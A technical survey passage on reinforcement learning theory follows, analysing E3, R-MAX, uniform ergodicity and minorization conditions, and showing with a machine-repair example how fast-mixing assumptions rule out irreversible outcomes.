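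Both computations use value iteration, a method that works backward from the last step to the first, and take time proportional to $N^2T$.

Suppose $r = 0.1$ and the machine starts out working. During balanced wandering, the operator alternates between careful and fast running, and waits whenever the machine is broken. The machine then works about two thirds of the time, so the working state becomes known first. In the known-state model, running fast leads to $s_0$ with probability 0.1, while running carefully earns 0.8 at every step without leaving the known states. The exploitation plan is to run carefully, which meets the benchmark of 0.8 and doesn't require good estimates for the broken state. Kearns and Singh emphasize that E3 may never build a complete model if a partial one is enough for high return.

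### Where T enters the proof

Two lemmas carry most of the argument. The Simulation Lemma states how accurate the model has to be. Let $G_{\max}$ be the largest possible average reward over $T$ steps, which is at most $R_{\max}$. If every estimated reward and transition probability is within

$$O\left(\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{NTG_{\max}}\Big)^2\right)$$

of the true value, then the average reward over $T$ steps in the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, from every starting state.

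$T$ appears because errors build up over a plan of $T$ steps. The proof first sets aside all paths that contain a very unlikely transition, with probability at most $\beta$. There are at most $N$ such transitions from each state and $T$ opportunities to take one, so these paths have total probability at most $\beta NT$. On the remaining paths, an estimation error of $\alpha$ changes each transition probability by a factor of at most $1\pm\alpha/\beta$, and the probability of a whole path by at most the $T$-th power of this factor. Kearns and Singh choose $\beta=\sqrt\alpha$ and make $\alpha$ small enough to control both errors, which leads to the square in the accuracy above. Since halving the error of an estimate takes about four times as much data, the number of tries per action is

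$$m_{\text{known}}=O\left(\Big(\frac{NTG_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^4\mathrm{Var}_{\max}\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the rewards.

The Explore or Exploit Lemma concerns the learner's current state $s$, which must be known. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at least one of the following is true:

- Some plan in the known-state model has an average reward over $T$ steps within $\alpha$ of the best possible in the whole MDP from $s$.
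- Some plan reaches $s_0$ within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/G_{\max}$.

To prove this, take the best $T$-step plan in the real MDP and divide its paths into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the plan's return is more than $\alpha$ lower in the known-state model, the paths that leave must contribute at least $\alpha$ to its return in the real MDP. Each of these paths has a return of at most $G_{\max}$, so their combined probability is at least $\alpha/G_{\max}$. Following the plan is therefore a good way to explore, because it reaches an unknown state within $T$ steps with at least this probability.

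Here $T$ is only the length of the plan. The lemma holds for any $T$ and any MDP, including one with traps. The Simulation Lemma doesn't need fast mixing either. Kearns and Singh state its undiscounted version for policies that mix within about $T$ steps, but the proof compares the two models path by path and never uses the mixing assumption.

The proof uses the mixing property to relate $T$-step rewards to the gain. From every starting state, a policy in $\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}$ has an average reward over $T$ steps within $\varepsilon$ of its gain. Therefore, from any state the learner reaches, some plan earns at least $\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})-\varepsilon$ on average over the next $T$ steps. This step assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes, and $T$ limits how long the recovery may take.

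### How exploitation dilutes the cost of exploration

Every attempt to explore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$ of reaching an unknown state, and $Nm_{\text{known}}$ steps of balanced wandering are enough to make every state known. With high probability, the learner therefore makes at most

$$O\left(\frac{G_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\,N\log\frac N\delta\; m_{\text{known}}\right)$$

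attempts to explore, each of up to $T$ steps. In the worst case these attempts earn nothing, and balanced wandering may earn nothing either.

E3 makes up for this by exploiting for much longer than it explores. Each exploitation block has an expected average reward within $\varepsilon/2$ of the benchmark. After enough blocks, the reward actually collected in them is, with high probability, within $3\varepsilon/4$ of it. That leaves $\varepsilon/4$ for the cost of exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the benchmark is close to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, exploration that earns nothing can take up only about one step in 400. In general, the number of exploitation blocks has to exceed the number of exploration attempts by a factor of order $G_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The total number of actions is then

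$$O\left(NT\Big(\frac{G_{\max}}\varepsilon\Big)^2\log\frac N\delta\; m_{\text{known}}\right).$$

Substituting $m_{\text{known}}$ gives a bound that, ignoring the variance and the logarithms, grows as $N^5T^5/\varepsilon^6$ when rewards are at most 1. If the policy to match has a mixing time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, as careful running does, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^{11}$. Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to minimize these exponents. They concede that the bounds are too large to claim immediate practical relevance, but expect a practical version of the algorithm to do much better.

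With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's actual average reward over the whole run exceeds $\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})-\varepsilon$. The proof allows a probability of $\delta/3$ for each of three failures: some known state has bad estimates, attempts to explore fail too often, or the exploitation blocks yield less reward than expected. It does not include permanent damage from exploration among these failures. Exploitation can dilute the losses from exploration only if it still yields close to the benchmark after all the exploring, which is also why Kearns and Singh's learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes".

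### Full reward for reaching the unknown

The exploration plan treats every unknown state as if it gave the maximum reward forever. It does not account for the chance of getting back or for what the learner already knows about the danger of a transition.

This matters most in the version of E3 that does not receive the benchmark return and so cannot determine whether its exploitation plan is good enough. This version computes the exploration plan first and follows it whenever the probability of reaching $s_0$ within $T$ steps is at least $\varepsilon/(2G_{\max})$. Kearns and Singh point out that it explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it starts exploiting.

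In the earlier example with $r = 0.1$, suppose the operator knows the working state but not yet the broken state. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 800$ and rewards of at most 1, the operator explores if the chance of reaching an unknown state is at least 0.005. Running the machine fast for 800 steps is almost certain to break it, so the operator explores by running it fast until it breaks. It repeats this until the broken state is known too, even though it already estimates that careful running earns 0.8.

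Kearns and Singh suggest a more balanced variant that follows the exploration plan with a probability such as $1/t$ after $t$ actions and otherwise exploits. This would raise the reward during learning without changing the exploration plan.

In *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, Bossens and Bishop (2021) point out that E3 has no way to respect safety constraints or to return safely from unknown states. Their extension, E4, gives each action a safety cost in addition to its reward and sets a budget for the expected discounted total of these costs. When balanced wandering risks exceeding the budget, the learner switches to an escape plan that leads back to the known states as quickly as possible. Since it has little data on unknown states, it plans for the worst transition probabilities consistent with its observations or prior knowledge. Bossens and Bishop prove that with high probability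 E4 stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy among those that satisfy the constraint.

But they also assume that the MDP has a limited diameter, so that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the repair example this requires $r > 0$. An escape plan can shorten the agent's time in dangerous states, but only if it is possible to leave them.

### R-MAX

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified E3 by merging its two plans. The algorithm starts from a model in which every action in every state gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ and leads to a fictitious state that gives $R_{\max}$ forever. The agent always follows the best $T$-step plan for this model. After trying an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry for that action with its estimates. The agent never has to decide whether to explore, because the model assigns unknown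 actions such high rewards that the best plan usually includes them. The algorithm also works in two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent may try to keep the agent from learning.

Like E3, R-MAX takes the mixing time as an input, and its guarantee depends on it. The input $T$ is the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time of an optimal policy. With high probability, the algorithm achieves an expected return of $\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})-2\varepsilon$ within a number of steps polynomial in $T$ and the other parameters. The proof again shows that every $T$-step plan either achieves a return close to the benchmark or has a good chance of trying something unknown.

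$T$ also determines how often the agent has to try an action before its outcome counts as known. The threshold is at least

$$\Big(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^3,$$

a third power where E3 has a fourth. For the repair example with $r = 0.0008$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100{,}000$, this is about $5\times10^{23}$ tries of fast running, one in ten of which breaks the machine. Brafman and Tennenholtz themselves expect practical environments to have large mixing times and doubt that a polynomial bound is a useful guarantee there. They see no direct way around this, since a long mixing time comes from the environment and not from the learning process.

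### Multichain MDPs and the worst starting state

Everything so far assumes that each policy has a single gain. In a multichain MDP, the gain may depend on the starting state, so it is unclear what the learner should have to match. In Section 7 of their paper, Kearns and Singh describe two ways to extend the theorem.

One is to require only that, after polynomially many steps, the learner has a policy that is near-optimal from its current state. Kearns and Singh give this kind of guarantee for discounted reward, and it ignores damage the learner has already done. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which Kearns co-wrote, object that under the discounted guarantee the learner may stop in a state where even the best return is poor. They ask instead that the states a learner visits be, on average, almost as valuable as those an optimal policy visits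 in the long run. They suspect that E3 meets this stricter requirement, but they assume a unichain MDP, which rules out the repair example with $r = 0$.

Kakade's thesis takes a related approach and counts the steps at which an agent explores instead of exploiting. The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists the thesis as the work that removed the mixing-time assumption. An operator whose machine is beyond repair has nothing left to gain from exploring, so a permanent breakdown does not add to this count.

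The extension that Kearns and Singh write out formally changes the benchmark. Each starting state now has its own gain $J^\pi(s)$, and the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time is the smallest $T$ after which the average reward from every state stays within $\varepsilon$ of that state's own gain. The benchmark is the best policy's gain from its worst starting state:

$$\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})=\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}}\;\min_s J^\pi(s).$$

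With these definitions, they state, all of their undiscounted results extend to arbitrary MDPs "without modification". They call the change small and necessary.

In the repair example it makes a large difference. The table gives the values for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Repair probability | Policy | Gain from working | Gain from broken | Mixing time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 800 |
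| 0.1 | fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.0008 | careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.0008 | fast | 0.008 | 0.008 | 985 |
| 0 | careful | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | fast | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

As $r$ falls toward zero, the mixing time of careful running grows without limit. At $r = 0$ it drops to a single step, because a working machine earns exactly 0.8 at every step and a broken one earns exactly 0, so the average reward from each state equals its gain from the first step. By mixing time alone, the environment with the unrepairable machine is the easiest of the three.

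The theorem accounts for this loss only through its benchmark, $\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})$, which is 0 for every $T$ because both policies have gain 0 from the broken state. The theorem then guarantees an average reward above $-\varepsilon$, which every learner achieves because no reward is negative. E3 would probably break the machine early, because balanced wandering tries fast running on every second step and the first breakdown comes after about 20 steps on average. The theorem still holds even though the learner earns nothing after the breakdown.

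The guarantee is still useful in some MDPs with a trap. Suppose again that the first repair leaves a weld that permanently cuts output by a tenth, and that $r$ lies between 0 and 0.4. Careful running then has a gain of 0.8 before the first breakdown and 0.72 afterward. The worst-start benchmark is 0.72, so for a large enough $T$ the theorem guarantees nearly that much. The learner could still lose the remaining 0.08 per step forever without violating the guarantee.

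The minimum also includes states that the learner may never enter. If the model contains a state for a scrapped machine, with gain 0, the benchmark is 0 even if no action leads to that state. Removing unreachable states from the model solves this problem, but a state with even a tiny probability of being reached is still included in the minimum.

Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value by its worst starting state from the outset, and they defend this as the only reasonable choice. In their example, the agent starts in a state where one action is good and every other action leads to a state of very low value. As in Kosoy's pair of environments, an agent without prior knowledge cannot know which action to take. Brafman and Tennenholtz say their results are mainly of interest for irreducible games, in which every state is reachable from every other under any fixed deterministic policies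 the players follow. They equate irreducibility with the ergodicity assumption in E3, but careful running with $r > 0$ meets only Kearns and Singh's weaker condition.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) explicitly restrict *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* to ergodic games. For other games, they see "little point in theoretical discussions of learning", because an agent's first choices can do irreversible harm before it knows anything about the game.

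## Uniform ergodicity and minorization, and what they rule out

Many theorems after E3 require a short mixing time for every policy, an assumption researchers usually state as uniform ergodicity or a minorization condition. The two are equivalent in a finite MDP, and both rule out every irreversible outcome that the agent could have avoided.

### Two ways to state the condition

A Markov chain with transition matrix $P$ and stationary distribution $\mu$ is uniformly ergodic if there are constants $M$ and $\rho<1$ such that

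$$\|P^t(s,\cdot)-\mu\|_{TV}\le M\rho^t\quad\text{for every starting state } s \text{ and every } t.$$

"Uniformly" means that the same $M$ and $\rho$ apply to every starting state. A chain is uniformly ergodic if the distance to its stationary distribution from the worst starting state ever drops below 1/2, because that distance then shrinks geometrically. The threshold cannot be higher, because in a two-state chain that never leaves its starting state, an even mixture of the two states is stationary and the distance to it stays at exactly 1/2. A finite chain is uniformly ergodic exactly when it has a single recurrent class and that class is aperiodic.

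The minorization condition, also known as the Doeblin condition, compares the starting states with each other. It holds for $m$ steps and a weight $\beta>0$ if there is a distribution $\psi$ with

$$P^m(s,s')\ge\beta\,\psi(s')\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } s'.$$

Wherever the chain starts, a fraction $\beta$ of its distribution after $m$ steps is then the same. To find the largest possible weight, take the smallest probability of reaching each state and add these up:

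$$\beta_m=\sum_{s'}\min_s P^m(s,s').$$

Under "always careful" in the repair example, a working machine works at the next step with probability 1, and a broken one does with probability $r$. Their probabilities of being broken at the next step are 0 and $1-r$, respectively. The smaller probability is $r$ for the working state and 0 for the broken state, so the one-step weight is $r$, and $\psi$ puts all its probability on the working state.

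*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) uses either condition to define a uniformly ergodic chain. If a finite chain has one aperiodic recurrent class, then after enough steps it can be in any state of that class from any starting state, so the distributions from all starting states share a positive weight. A coupling argument proves the converse.

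### The coupling proof

A coupling runs two copies of a chain with linked random choices, in such a way that each copy on its own still follows $P$. If the one-step condition holds with weight $\beta<1$, each row of the transition matrix splits into a shared part and a remainder:

$$P(s,\cdot)=\beta\,\psi+(1-\beta)\,R(s,\cdot).$$

The remainder $R$ is a transition matrix because minorization ensures that none of its entries is negative. A copy can therefore draw its next state from $\psi$ with probability $\beta$, regardless of its current state, and otherwise move according to $R$.

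Now take any two starting distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$.

1. Draw the two starting states jointly, so that they differ with probability $\|\nu-\nu'\|_{TV}$. No joint draw can make this probability smaller.
2. If the two states are equal, let both copies make the same move, so that they stay together.
3. If the states differ, flip one coin for both copies. With probability $\beta$ they both move to the same draw from $\psi$ and meet. Otherwise each moves separately according to $R$.

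After one step the copies differ with probability at most $(1-\beta)\|\nu-\nu'\|_{TV}$. The total variation distance between their distributions cannot be larger than this, because two copies that are in the same state agree about every event. Therefore

$$\|\nu P-\nu'P\|_{TV}\le(1-\beta)\,\|\nu-\nu'\|_{TV}.$$

Since $P$ leaves $\mu$ unchanged, setting $\nu'=\mu$ shows that each step multiplies the distance to stationarity by at most $1-\beta$, so the distance is at most $(1-\beta)^t$ after $t$ steps. The stationary distribution is also unique, because the inequality would force the distance between two stationary distributions to shrink even though $P$ changes neither. If the condition holds only for $P^m$, the same argument gives the bound $(1-\beta)^{\lfloor t/m\rfloor}$. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* derives the one-step inequality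 algebraically from the same matrix $R$.

A one-step weight of $\beta$ therefore means the mixing time is at most $\ln 4/\beta$, or about $1.39/\beta$, rounded up. For "always careful" the rate is exact. A broken machine is still broken after $t$ steps with probability $(1-r)^t$, which is also the distance between its state distribution and the stationary distribution.

### Minorization time

The shared part may be small after one step and large after several, so the minorization time depends on both the number of steps $m$ and the shared weight $\beta$. It is the smallest value of $m/\beta$ for which the condition holds. Under "always careful", the shared weight after $m$ steps is $1-(1-r)^m$, which is at most $mr$. The ratio is therefore smallest at one step, and the minorization time is $1/r$, the average length of a repair.

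Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, relate this quantity to the mixing time:

$$t_{\text{minorize}}\le 22\,t_{\text{mix}}\le 22\log(16)\,t_{\text{minorize}}.$$

The mixing time is thus between 1/22 and 2.77 times the minorization time. The upper limit is the coupling bound with some allowance for rounding.

The lower limit is less obvious, because a chain can mix before there is any state it could have reached from every starting state. Suppose an agent moves among four rooms, at each step picking one of the other three at random. After one step its distribution is within 1/4 of uniform, so the mixing time is 1. But the agent cannot be in the room it has just left, so no room can be reached from all four in one step, and the weight is zero. After two steps the weight is 8/9, which gives a minorization time of 2.25.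 Aldous, Lovász and Winkler (1997), in *Mixing times for uniformly ergodic Markov chains*, proved that many measures of mixing time agree up to universal constants.

### Which policies, how many steps, which states

These definitions apply to a single chain, but an MDP has one chain for every policy. Some proofs require the condition for only one policy. For example, the mixing argument in *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) uses uniform ergodicity of the behavior policy, which collects the data. A uniformly ergodic chain can still contain a trap. If $r=0$, an operator who runs the machine fast from time to time will eventually break it permanently. The resulting chain is uniformly ergodic because its only recurrent class is the broken state, which is aperiodic.

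Wang et al. and Chen et al. require a finite minorization time for every deterministic policy. The number of steps, the weight and the shared distribution may differ between policies. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of their minorization times bounds them all.

There are infinitely many randomized policies, so a common bound on their mixing times needs a separate proof. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* shows that such a bound exists if every policy mixes. The distance to stationarity after a given number of steps changes continuously with the policy, so a number of steps that suffices for one policy also suffices for all policies close to it. Finitely many such neighborhoods cover all policies, and the largest of their step counts suffices for every policy. The proof does not give the bound's value.

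The argument fails if even one policy does not mix. With $r=0$, an operator who runs fast with probability $q$ has a mixing time of about $13.9/q$, which is finite for every $q>0$ but grows without bound as $q$ approaches 0. At $q=0$ the policy is "always careful", which does not mix.

Some papers also require the condition to hold after a single step. *Relax but stay in control* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2018) assumes that one step under any policy brings any two state distributions closer by a fixed factor, which requires any two states to have a possible next state in common. The four rooms meet this requirement, even though no room can be reached in one step from all four. The requirement fails if a broken machine always spends one step in a workshop before working again. Under a careful operator, a working machine keeps working, while a broken one moves to the workshop, so the two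 states have no next state in common. After two steps the machine works wherever it started, so the minorization condition holds with weight 1.

The most demanding minorization condition has a single distribution $\nu$ and a single weight $\alpha$ for all states and actions:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\ge\alpha\,\nu(s')\quad\text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } s'.$$

The coupling proof then applies to all policies at once and gives explicit constants. The repair example satisfies this condition for any $r$ between 0 and 0.9, again with weight $r$ and the working state as the shared part.

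Uniform ergodicity allows a state to have long-run probability zero, as the broken state does under "always careful". *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* assumes that every policy induces an irreducible chain, which gives each state a positive long-run probability. In a finite MDP, these probabilities then have a positive lower bound that holds for all states and policies. The paper also explains how to relax irreducibility to a single aperiodic recurrent class per policy. Its results keep their form, but the lower bound no longer holds, and one of the constants that depended on it requires a separate assumption.

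### A unichain MDP that does not mix

A unichain MDP need not be uniformly ergodic, because the unichain condition requires one recurrent class per policy but does not require that class to be aperiodic. Suppose that fast running breaks the machine every time and that a repair takes exactly one step. The MDP is unichain, but under the "always fast" policy the machine alternates between the two states, so its state distribution always stays at distance 1/2 from the stationary one.

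Lee and Ryu make the same point in their work on fitted Q-iteration, using an example from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The terminology does not always reflect the difference. Chen and colleagues describe uniform ergodicity as a stronger version of the unichain property but also use the two terms as synonyms.

Periodicity is easy to remove. If fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.99 instead of 1, the chain mixes in 70 steps. Another remedy is to make the chain lazy, so that it stays where it is with some fixed probability and otherwise moves as before, which leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. The Q-learning paper uses a lazy version of the behavior policy's chain for this reason. But laziness adds no paths between states, so it cannot help when a policy has two recurrent classes.

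### Avoidable irreversible outcomes

**Proposition.** Let $C$ be a set of states that no action can leave. If some policy has a positive probability of never entering $C$ from some state outside $C$, then this policy has at least two recurrent classes, and the MDP is not uniformly ergodic.

*Proof.* No action leads out of $C$, so this policy's chain cannot leave $C$. Every finite set that a chain cannot leave contains a recurrent class, so $C$ contains one. With probability 1, a run that stays out of $C$ forever eventually enters a recurrent class. This class cannot overlap with $C$, since the chain would then visit $C$. The policy therefore has two separate recurrent classes.

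Start the chain once in each class. After any number of steps, the two runs have no possible state in common. The shared weight is therefore zero for every $m$, and the minorization condition fails. The distance between the two distributions is always 1, so at least one of them is at distance 1/2 or more from any proposed stationary distribution. ∎

The proof does not use rewards, so it holds whether $C$ is better or worse than the rest of the environment. Uniform ergodicity excludes the harmless weld because a careful operator can avoid it forever. It also excludes permanent improvements that the agent could decline. Suppose an irreversible upgrade raises the reward for careful running from 0.8 to 0.9. An operator who never installs it never reaches the upgraded states, so this MDP is not uniformly ergodic either.

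Uniform ergodicity can fail even when every change is reversible, as it does in the two-room example because of the policy "always stay".

Some Q-learning papers instead assume a reference state that every deterministic policy can reach from every starting state. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) lists this condition separately from unichain, recurrence and uniform mixing. It also rules out avoidable closed sets. The reference state must be reachable from inside such a set $C$, so it must lie in $C$, but then a deterministic policy that stays out of $C$ never reaches it.

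### Irreversible outcomes that no policy can avoid

The proposition implies that every policy in a uniformly ergodic MDP enters every closed set with probability 1. Permanent damage is therefore possible only if it eventually happens under every policy.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind. It considers MDPs with an absorbing set in which all rewards are zero, and assumes that every stationary policy is certain to reach this set. The expected time until absorption then has a single bound that holds for all policies and starting states. If the absorbing set is a single state, the MDP is uniformly ergodic, even though the process can never leave that state.

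To model a machine that wears out, let $r=0$ and suppose careful running also breaks it, with probability 0.01 per step. Every policy then ends in the broken state. "Always careful" mixes in 138 steps and "always fast" in 14, so the MDP is uniformly ergodic. Careful running earns 80 units on average before the breakdown and fast running earns 10, but both have gain 0. Every policy is gain-optimal, so a guarantee of near-optimal gain holds for any algorithm. The broken state is not a trap in the strict sense, because the best gain outside it is no higher than the gain inside.

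Irreducibility excludes this case too. A chain that cannot leave a set $C$ cannot reach the states outside it, so under an irreducible policy the only closed set is the whole state space. If every policy is irreducible, every possible accident is reversible. But every policy also keeps returning to every state, including the worst, which excludes perfectly safe policies such as "always careful" with $r>0$.

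### Fast mixing is not a sign of safety

The table applies the definitions to the original repair example, in which running the machine carefully never breaks it. The shared weight is the one-step weight over all states and actions.

| Repair probability | Shared weight | Mixing time, careful | Mixing time, fast | Gain, careful | Gain, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
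| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1,733 | 13 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 14 | 0.8 from working, 0 from broken | 0 |

When $r=0$, the "always fast" policy breaks the machine permanently, yet it mixes in 14 steps. The "always careful" policy keeps a working machine working, but its mixing time is infinite because it has no unique stationary distribution.

"Always careful" with $r=0.1$ also mixes in 14 steps. Under "always careful", a broken machine has a 10 percent chance per step of being repaired and then works forever. Under "always fast", a working machine has a 10 percent chance per step of breaking and then stays broken. The two chains therefore have the same mixing time, but their gains are 0.8 and 0. The mixing time measures how quickly the starting state stops mattering, regardless of whether the chain ends up in a good state. If fast running always broke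 the machine at once and no repair were possible, "always fast" would mix in one step.

The repair example satisfies uniform ergodicity for every $r>0$, however small, so the condition holds whether damage takes an hour or a century to repair. The difference shows up only in the mixing time, and the theorems require more data as the mixing time grows.

A small error in the model can also change $r>0$ to $r=0$. Chen and colleagues study policies that have to perform well in every environment in an uncertainty set around an estimated model. They warn that the usual sets can include environments that are not unichain, for which the standard Bellman equations fail. One way they measure the difference between models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ when the repair probability changes from $r$ to 0. This is close to $r$ when $r$ is small, so for $r=0.0008$, any uncertainty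 set with a radius above roughly 0.0008 includes the machine that cannot be repaired. Chen and colleagues' guarantees require a sufficiently small radius.

### Is the assumption only a technical convenience?

Researchers mostly defend the condition as a way to keep the mathematics simple. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), the unichain assumption gives every stationary policy a well-defined long-run frequency for each state and action, and allows linear programming to find an optimal policy. Aperiodicity makes the sums that define the bias converge. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* calls irreducibility together with aperiodicity a "standard regularity condition". Wang and colleagues (2023) add the practical argument that in many engineering and management problems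 "viable policies must be stable", and that the chain of a reasonable policy typically settles into one steady state.

This defense is convincing for aperiodicity, since making the chain lazy restores convergence without changing any policy's gain. It also works fairly well for irreducibility, which authors can often relax by accepting different constants. The defense is much weaker for the requirement that every policy have a single recurrent class.

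The long-run average reward is well defined without this requirement. Lee and Ryu point out that even a multichain MDP has an optimal average reward, though it may depend on the starting state. The requirement adds that each policy has the same gain from every state, so nothing the agent does early on can lower the best gain still available to it. This holds, for example, if someone can repair a machine the agent breaks, but not if the damage is permanent.

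The practical argument concerns reasonable policies, but the formal condition must hold for all policies. At $r=0$, the reasonable policy violates it. A factory manager would call careful operation stable because the machine keeps working, but the resulting chain has two recurrent classes. Reckless operation produces a chain that converges from every starting state.

Limiting the theory to policies that converge would not solve this problem. Guan and colleagues define regret relative to the best policy with a unique stationary distribution, and they also assume that all policies mix. Without the mixing assumption, their definition would apply to the repair example with $r=0$, where the policies with a unique stationary distribution are those that sometimes run the machine fast. All of these have gain 0. The comparison would exclude "always careful", so a learner that broke the machine at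 the first opportunity would have no regret.

Uniform ergodicity also ensures one long run can provide enough data. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* notes that in a multichain MDP a single run may not cover all the relevant states, so the learner may need several. In the repair example with $r=0$, each additional run from a working machine requires another working machine.

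The strongest evidence that the assumption is a convenience comes from results that do without it. Wang and colleagues (2026) prove bounds for learning a near-optimal policy under discounted reward with no mixing or minorization condition. Their bounds depend on the span of the optimal discounted values, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, the learner has a generative model, a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. It can therefore keep sampling what happens when a working machine runs fast, even after simulated machines have broken.

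Irreversibility still affects these bounds through the span. With $r=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a working machine has value 80 and a broken one has value 0, so the span is 80, close to its maximum of 100. The learner then needs almost as much data as in the worst case, but all of it comes from simulated steps. An agent that must learn on a single real machine cannot use a simulator in place of uniform ergodicity. For that agent, the assumption means that no avoidable mistake is permanent.

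## Uniform mixing in model-free average-reward learning

E3 and R-MAX estimate transition probabilities and plan with them. A model-free learner stores only a policy or a table of action values, which takes less memory and extends more easily to large problems. The action value is the head start of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)-J^\pi+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

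This quantity depends on the whole future, but a learner with a single run has to estimate it from segments of limited length. The learner's policy changes as it learns, so its current state partly depends on earlier policies. It also cannot plan a route to a state that it has little data on. Uniform mixing makes short segments informative and limits the influence of old policies. Many papers also assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, so the learner does not need to plan how to reach them.

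### Changing policies in a known environment

Most of these proofs use an approach from *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009), in which the learner knows the transition probabilities. An adversary chooses a new reward function at every step and reveals it afterward, and the learner competes with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

An expert algorithm, a standard tool for repeated choices, gives each option a weight and shifts weight toward options that have done well. Treating every policy as an option is impractical, since 20 states with two actions each already allow about a million deterministic policies. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a separate expert algorithm over the actions in each state, with the action values of the current policy as its rewards. This works because any two policies satisfy

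$$J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}=\sum_s\mu^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The weights $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ come from the fixed comparison policy $\pi'$, so they stay the same as the learner updates its policy $\pi$. If the expert algorithm in every state has low regret, the sequence of policies does too.

This identity is about gains, but the learner collects rewards in whatever state it happens to be. To connect the two, Even-Dar and colleagues assume a number $\tau$ such that, for every policy and any two state distributions,

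$$\|\nu P^\pi-\nu'P^\pi\|_{TV}\le e^{-1/\tau}\,\|\nu-\nu'\|_{TV}.$$

In the repair example, "always careful" contracts most slowly, with a factor of $1-r$, so $\tau$ is about $1/r$. The condition keeps all action values below $3\tau$, which limits the regret of the expert algorithms.

It also limits the drift. At step $t$, the expert algorithms change the policy by at most $\sqrt{\log|A|/t}$ per step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A policy from $k$ steps ago can therefore differ from the current one by an amount proportional to $k$, but its influence on the current state has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-k/\tau}$. Summing $k\,e^{-k/\tau}$ over all $k$ gives about $\tau^2$. The learner's average reward over $T$ steps consequently falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

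$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}}$$

plus smaller terms. The number of states does not appear in the bound. For the shortfall to drop to 0.01, the repair example needs about 900 million steps with $r=0.1$ and about $2.7\times10^{17}$ with $r=0.0008$. With $r=0$ the drift argument fails completely, because an operator who gives up fast running after a breakdown still has a broken machine, however long ago the policy changed.

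Even-Dar and colleagues mistakenly present the contraction as a consequence of the unichain condition. The machine that always spends one step in a workshop is unichain but violates the one-step contraction. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) likewise describes their setting only as the class of MDPs in which every policy has a single recurrent class. When $\tau$ is unreasonably large, Even-Dar and colleagues suggest competing only with policies that mix within a chosen horizon, as E3 does. They list relaxing the mixing and unichain assumptions as a direction for future research.

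### POLITEX and its successors

*POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to unknown transition probabilities and to value functions approximated from features of the states and actions. The algorithm runs each policy for a phase of fixed length and estimates its action values. The next policy is a softmax over the sum of all estimates so far. The paper lists uniformly fast mixing as a separate assumption and notes that it implies a single recurrent class.

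The regret bound grows as $T^{3/4}$, apart from a term for the approximation error. This rate comes from dividing the run into $\sqrt T$ phases of $\sqrt T$ steps. An estimate from $\sqrt T$ steps has an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, which adds regret of order $T^{3/4}$ over the run. The rewards in each phase also deviate from the gain of its policy, partly through chance and partly because the state distribution takes time to adjust after each change of policy. The mixing assumption bounds the total deviation by the mixing time multiplied by the number of phases and the square root of their length, which again gives $T^{3/4}$.

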